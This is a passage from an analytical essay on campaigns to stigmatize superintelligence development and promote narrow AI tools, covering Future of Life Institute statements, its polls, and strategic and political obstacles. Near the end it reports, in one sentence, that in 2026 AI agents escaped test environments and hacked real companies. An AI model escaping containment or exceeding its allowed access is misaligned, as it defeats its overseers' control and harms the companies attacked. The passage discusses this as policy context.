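Miller later argued online with Oliver Habryka about how widely the stigma should spread. Miller wrote that he had no problem with people who develop self-driving cars or better matchmaking apps. He wanted terms to separate "safe, narrow, non-agentic AI" from attempts to build a "Sand God", his nickname for superintelligence, and said only the people behind those attempts needed to be highly stigmatized. Elsewhere in the same discussions, he wanted to stigmatize everyone "associated with" building such systems. That broader standard could include a biologist who works on AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, whom the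 narrower one could exempt. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, objected that the talk demonized much of the AI safety community, and that sympathetic listeners would then discount the people who had worked hardest to understand the risks.

Miller doesn't expect narrow AI to draw customers away from the big companies. He calls a boycott of them "virtually impossible", because hundreds of millions of people can't suddenly abandon Gmail or Windows. He would rather attack the reputation of the developers, whose friends and relatives can withdraw their respect without giving up any product. This doesn't require a substitute for users, but developers may need other respectable work, which narrow AI provides.

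The best-known campaign document is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories. Its introduction begins with the health and prosperity that "innovative AI tools" may bring. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), proposes controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

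Several signatories cited those tools to argue that nobody needs superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore each called it "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" for it. They were rejecting the kind of excuse that Piazza and colleagues found among meat eaters, who defend eating meat as necessary. If biologists can cure diseases with safer tools, a company can't defend its risks as necessary for finding cures. The signatories assumed that tools could deliver most of the benefit, but Aguirre's view and the results of Sytsma's economic model differ on that point.

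The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but it also criticizes ordinary chatbots. Unions, churches, parents' groups and researchers settled its 33 principles at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. They rejected a "race to replace" people and preferred "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". They wanted companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and they wanted criminal penalties for some executives. The signatories want people to control AI, but they don't require it to be narrow or non-agentic. They would permit even highly autonomous systems after an independent review, which would have to come before development where it isn't obvious that people could control the system.

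They didn't define that control in detail. In May 2026 Aguirre published *A Better Path*, a series of essays meant to fill the gap. Its launch text, reposted as *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (2026), lists questions the declaration left open, including what "meaningful human control" requires technically and how the law should assign liability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about the essays, Aguirre recommends tools built for a purpose, limits on access, guardrails outside the system and international cooperation.

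The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which also deals with nuclear weapons, condemns a much more specific activity, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people. Its signatories want no organization to start this process unless someone can monitor and halt it. Consumers don't buy self-improvement, so they lose nothing directly by condemning it. Only the companies and governments that want faster AI research would need a substitute.

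### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute also published the polls that its campaigners quote. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, who were given short descriptions of both kinds of AI. Of these, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. For expert-level AI the figure was 57%, with 40% wanting to wait and 17% saying never. The gap is only seven points, so most of the public's objection seems to apply to AI that could do an expert's job, which a ban on superintelligence alone would allow.

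Just 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose the fastest option as an opponent. On superhuman AI, about 31% chose neither that option nor a delay or ban, and some of them may have had no opinion.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 about the declaration's principles. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely, and 9% disagreed. In the question that came closest to comparing tools with agents, 77% preferred a statement in which people decide what to delegate to AI and can stop it, and 11% preferred one in which AI gets more independence for the sake of speed and scale.

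The headline result, 80% to 10%, is harder to interpret because the winning statement combined human control with privacy, protection for children and limits on concentrated power, while the other favored fast progress and light regulation. A parent who worried only about chatbots befriending children would have chosen the winning statement, whatever they thought of tools and agents. The institute also wrote the principles it was testing, and support might be lower if a neutral pollster chose the wording.

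Neither summary reports a question about narrow AI as a replacement for general AI, such as whether people would give up ChatGPT if they could keep a translation program, a tutor for one subject and better medical software. In the threshold model, the answers give some idea of H, the weight people put on the harm, but not of q, the replacement share.

One result suggests that people don't judge AI mainly by how general it is. By 73% to 15%, voters preferred a statement that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection over one that would allow AI tutors, coaches or companions if users want them. Yet a tutor that teaches only fractions is as narrow as a weather model. The question groups tutors with companions, so it can't show which of them bothered people, but a campaign shouldn't assume that voters will welcome a product because it does only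 one thing.

The institute's summary of its 2025 poll also cites a Pew Research finding that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which is a loss of legitimacy but not yet stigma.

### Telling one kind of AI from the other

Narrower AI is harder to tell from frontier AI than a wind farm is from a coal plant. A data center that trains a weather model looks much like one that trains a chatbot, and both may use the same chips and similar methods. The same company may also make both kinds of AI. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold and GraphCast as well as Gemini, so an investor can't divest from Gemini without also divesting from AlphaFold. If investors spared companies that also make the substitute, as Norway's fund seemed to do with oil companies, every leading AI company could claim an exemption.

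Limits on computing power are a partial answer. Narrow systems usually need much less of it, so regulators could restrict the largest training runs and leave most narrow systems alone. But Aguirre, who favors such limits, points out that many designs lie between totally narrow and fully general. A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If the computing needed to train a given system fell fourfold each year, a system that needs 64 times the limit today would fit under it in three years.

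For now, outsiders can also easily identify which companies to condemn without inspecting any chips, because many leading developers say openly that they want to build superintelligence. But a successful stigma would give these companies a strong reason to stop stating that goal while continuing the research.

Customers can also turn a tool into an agent after buying it, for example with a short program that repeatedly queries a predictor for the next action. The declaration's signatories would make both the developer and the company that deploys the system liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, so a customer who built a dangerous agent couldn't simply blame the tool. Limiting access would also help, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a customer, though not one who has downloaded a copy.

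Relabeling may be the hardest tactic to stop, as "light" cigarettes showed. Almost any AI product can be described as a tool. The declaration's signatories want to require honest descriptions of what a system can do and hold developers liable for false ones. In the 2026 poll, 83% of voters agreed with the first demand. Such a rule would cover a company that lied about its product's abilities, but might not cover one that truthfully sold a supervised assistant with a setting that turns the supervision off.

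AI companies could also adopt the campaign's own vocabulary. Siefring, in *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether being pro-human mainly means slowing innovation until the risks are gone or shaping new tools to serve people. A company could accept the second definition without changing its research.

### Harm from narrow systems

A campaign that recommends narrow AI may end up defending products that hurt people. Miller warns that superintelligence would take everyone's job, yet he has no objection to self-driving cars, which could take the jobs of taxi and truck drivers. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the superintelligence statement, said he wanted tools that help cure diseases but not AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements, neither of which requires superintelligence.

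Campaigners can reply that a substitute only has to be safer than the original. People recommend vapes and wind turbines even though vapes are addictive and turbines kill birds. A faulty program for reading X-rays can harm many patients, but doctors can discover the fault and stop using it. People might not be able to recover from building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

This is a good reply to someone who fears human extinction. It does little for a union that fears layoffs or a parent whose teenager talks to a chatbot all night, because narrow or closely supervised systems might cause the same harm. The coalition behind the declaration includes people with all these worries, so its members could oppose the same thing but disagree about what should replace it.

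Stigma may also spread to the substitute, since it tends to fall on a whole category. In a 2025 Quinnipiac University survey that asked about AI as a whole, 44% of American adults expected it to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. If people came to despise "AI", frontier developers might lose customers and recruits, but so might a company that makes software for detecting crop diseases. Campaigners hoping to move engineers and investors into narrow AI would then have made it less attractive to them, just as contempt for nicotine can discourage smokers from switching to vapes.

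### What users and companies would give up

Today's AI is useful every day, while the catastrophe that campaigners want to prevent is uncertain and may be years away. Many people who tell pollsters they want slower development might resist a law that took away their chatbot. Campaigners can avoid this conflict by targeting only superintelligence. That is probably the main reason the 2025 statement attracted signatories as different as the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

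Agents are a harder target. Voters in the 2026 poll chose human control over speed, but Stein found that developers increasingly download tools that let AI act. These findings are compatible because most voters don't write software and lose nothing obvious if a programmer must approve each step. Voter support could help pass a rule for all companies, but it is unlikely to persuade one company to go first and risk losing business.

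Even a company that wants to keep its experts may find that the available tools don't suit them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of CheXpert, a program that reads chest X-rays. When it disagreed with a radiologist, she could accept its statistical best guess or trust her own judgment. It couldn't discuss the case with her, so it couldn't help her reach a diagnosis that differed from both its guess and hers. Its designers built it to automate a task, although nobody could yet automate the radiologist's whole job.

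The Atlantic argues that developers could build a radiology program to collaborate with radiologists instead. If so, experience with today's narrow tools may lead companies to underestimate what better ones could do. But a program that can discuss an unusual case needs to understand ordinary language and a good deal of medicine, which makes it less narrow. The features that would make professionals welcome a tool may also make it more like the general systems it is supposed to replace.

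### Rival governments

Governments want AI partly because their rivals might get it. A tool that every country has gives none of them a lead, so for this purpose q is close to zero, as it was for the ski racer whose wax was nearly as fast. Some governments might accept narrower AI if it gave them better drones or codebreaking, but they would compete over those systems instead.

Miller replies that no country would gain a lead by building superintelligence. He compares the United States and China to drivers racing toward a cliff, who would both stop once they saw the edge. He argues that nobody would be tempted to cheat on a ban, because secretly building superintelligence would be civilizational suicide.

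That works only for governments that think the danger is as great as Miller does. To use invented numbers, suppose a government values being first at 100, losing control of the system at −1,000 and staying out at 0, and expects its rival to stay out. If p is the chance of losing control, building is the better choice when 100 × (1 − p) is greater than 1,000 × p, or when p is below about 9%. At 5%, building is worth 95 − 50 = 45. At 20%, the lowest estimate Miller attributes to most AI safety experts, it is worth 80 − 200 = −120, so the government would stay out willingly. Miller's own estimate is well over 50%.

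Even the government that estimates 20% might build if it thought its rival had already started. It would face the danger of the rival's system either way, and staying out would add the danger of domination by the rival. A shared belief in the cliff is therefore not enough to keep both from building. Each side also needs a way to check that the other has stopped, which narrow AI can't provide.

Some people with national security experience have accepted the campaign's argument, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who signed the superintelligence statement. But he is retired, as were the American commanders who supported the ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and China never joined that ban, and they would be the most important members of an AI agreement. A norm among countries without frontier AI companies would be easy to establish but would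 constrain very little.

### Whether AI needs a separate safe category

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an unusually dangerous technology for which people need a safe alternative. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to spread. They expect people to stay in control, partly because businesses have good reasons to avoid systems that make expensive mistakes. In their view, keeping powerful models away from most people would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with accidents. They prefer to strengthen society's defenses against particular harms.

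If they are right, the campaign is condemning the wrong thing. Companies would keep choosing supervised systems because those work better, and even without stigma the market would supply most of what tool AI promises. The limits many organizations place on their agents fit this prediction, but they may not last if competition pushes companies to drop human supervision, as Gwern expects.

Safety incidents may influence the public more than this debate does. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked real companies. These incidents could stigmatize autonomous AI in particular, and a consumer group's *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It* uses them to argue for a kill switch.

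### Who would campaign for the substitute

Most companies that made wind turbines and solar panels did not mine coal, so they gained from restrictions on coal and could lobby for them. Cigarette companies, by contrast, also sell many of the vapes. Frontier AI is closer to the vape market. Google, for example, makes both Gemini and AlphaFold, so it would gain little from a stigma on general AI that hurt Gemini and helped AlphaFold.

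Independent makers of narrow AI have more to gain, but only from certain restrictions. A company that sells specialized medical software would welcome a rule that kept hospitals from using general chatbots for the same work. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't bring it any customers, because nobody sells superintelligence yet. So although such a ban would require the public to give up the least, it would also attract the fewest commercial allies.

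The campaign's current allies are mostly unions, religious groups, parents' groups and nonprofits. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the declaration's supporters. The institute published a longer list, which includes many small businesses but no leading AI developer.

Workers have a strong economic interest in the campaign because they compete with AI that could do their jobs, but that interest doesn't extend to supporting narrow AI. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association endorsed the declaration, even though a program that only reads books aloud is a more immediate threat to its members than superintelligence. A rule that favored narrower machines would not help them as one that favored human narrators would. The same group can therefore be a reliable ally against frontier AI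 and still oppose the proposed substitute.

The campaign also has less money than its opponents. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states in 2026. Miller told the conference that AI lobbyists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars in Washington, though he gave no source.

New regulations could create businesses with a commercial interest in defending them, much as Germany's tariffs created companies that defended renewable energy. The declaration's signatories want independent reviews, safety tests and legal liability, which would bring work to auditors, testing laboratories and insurers. But these businesses would have less reason to want frontier AI replaced, because their new work would depend on risky systems.
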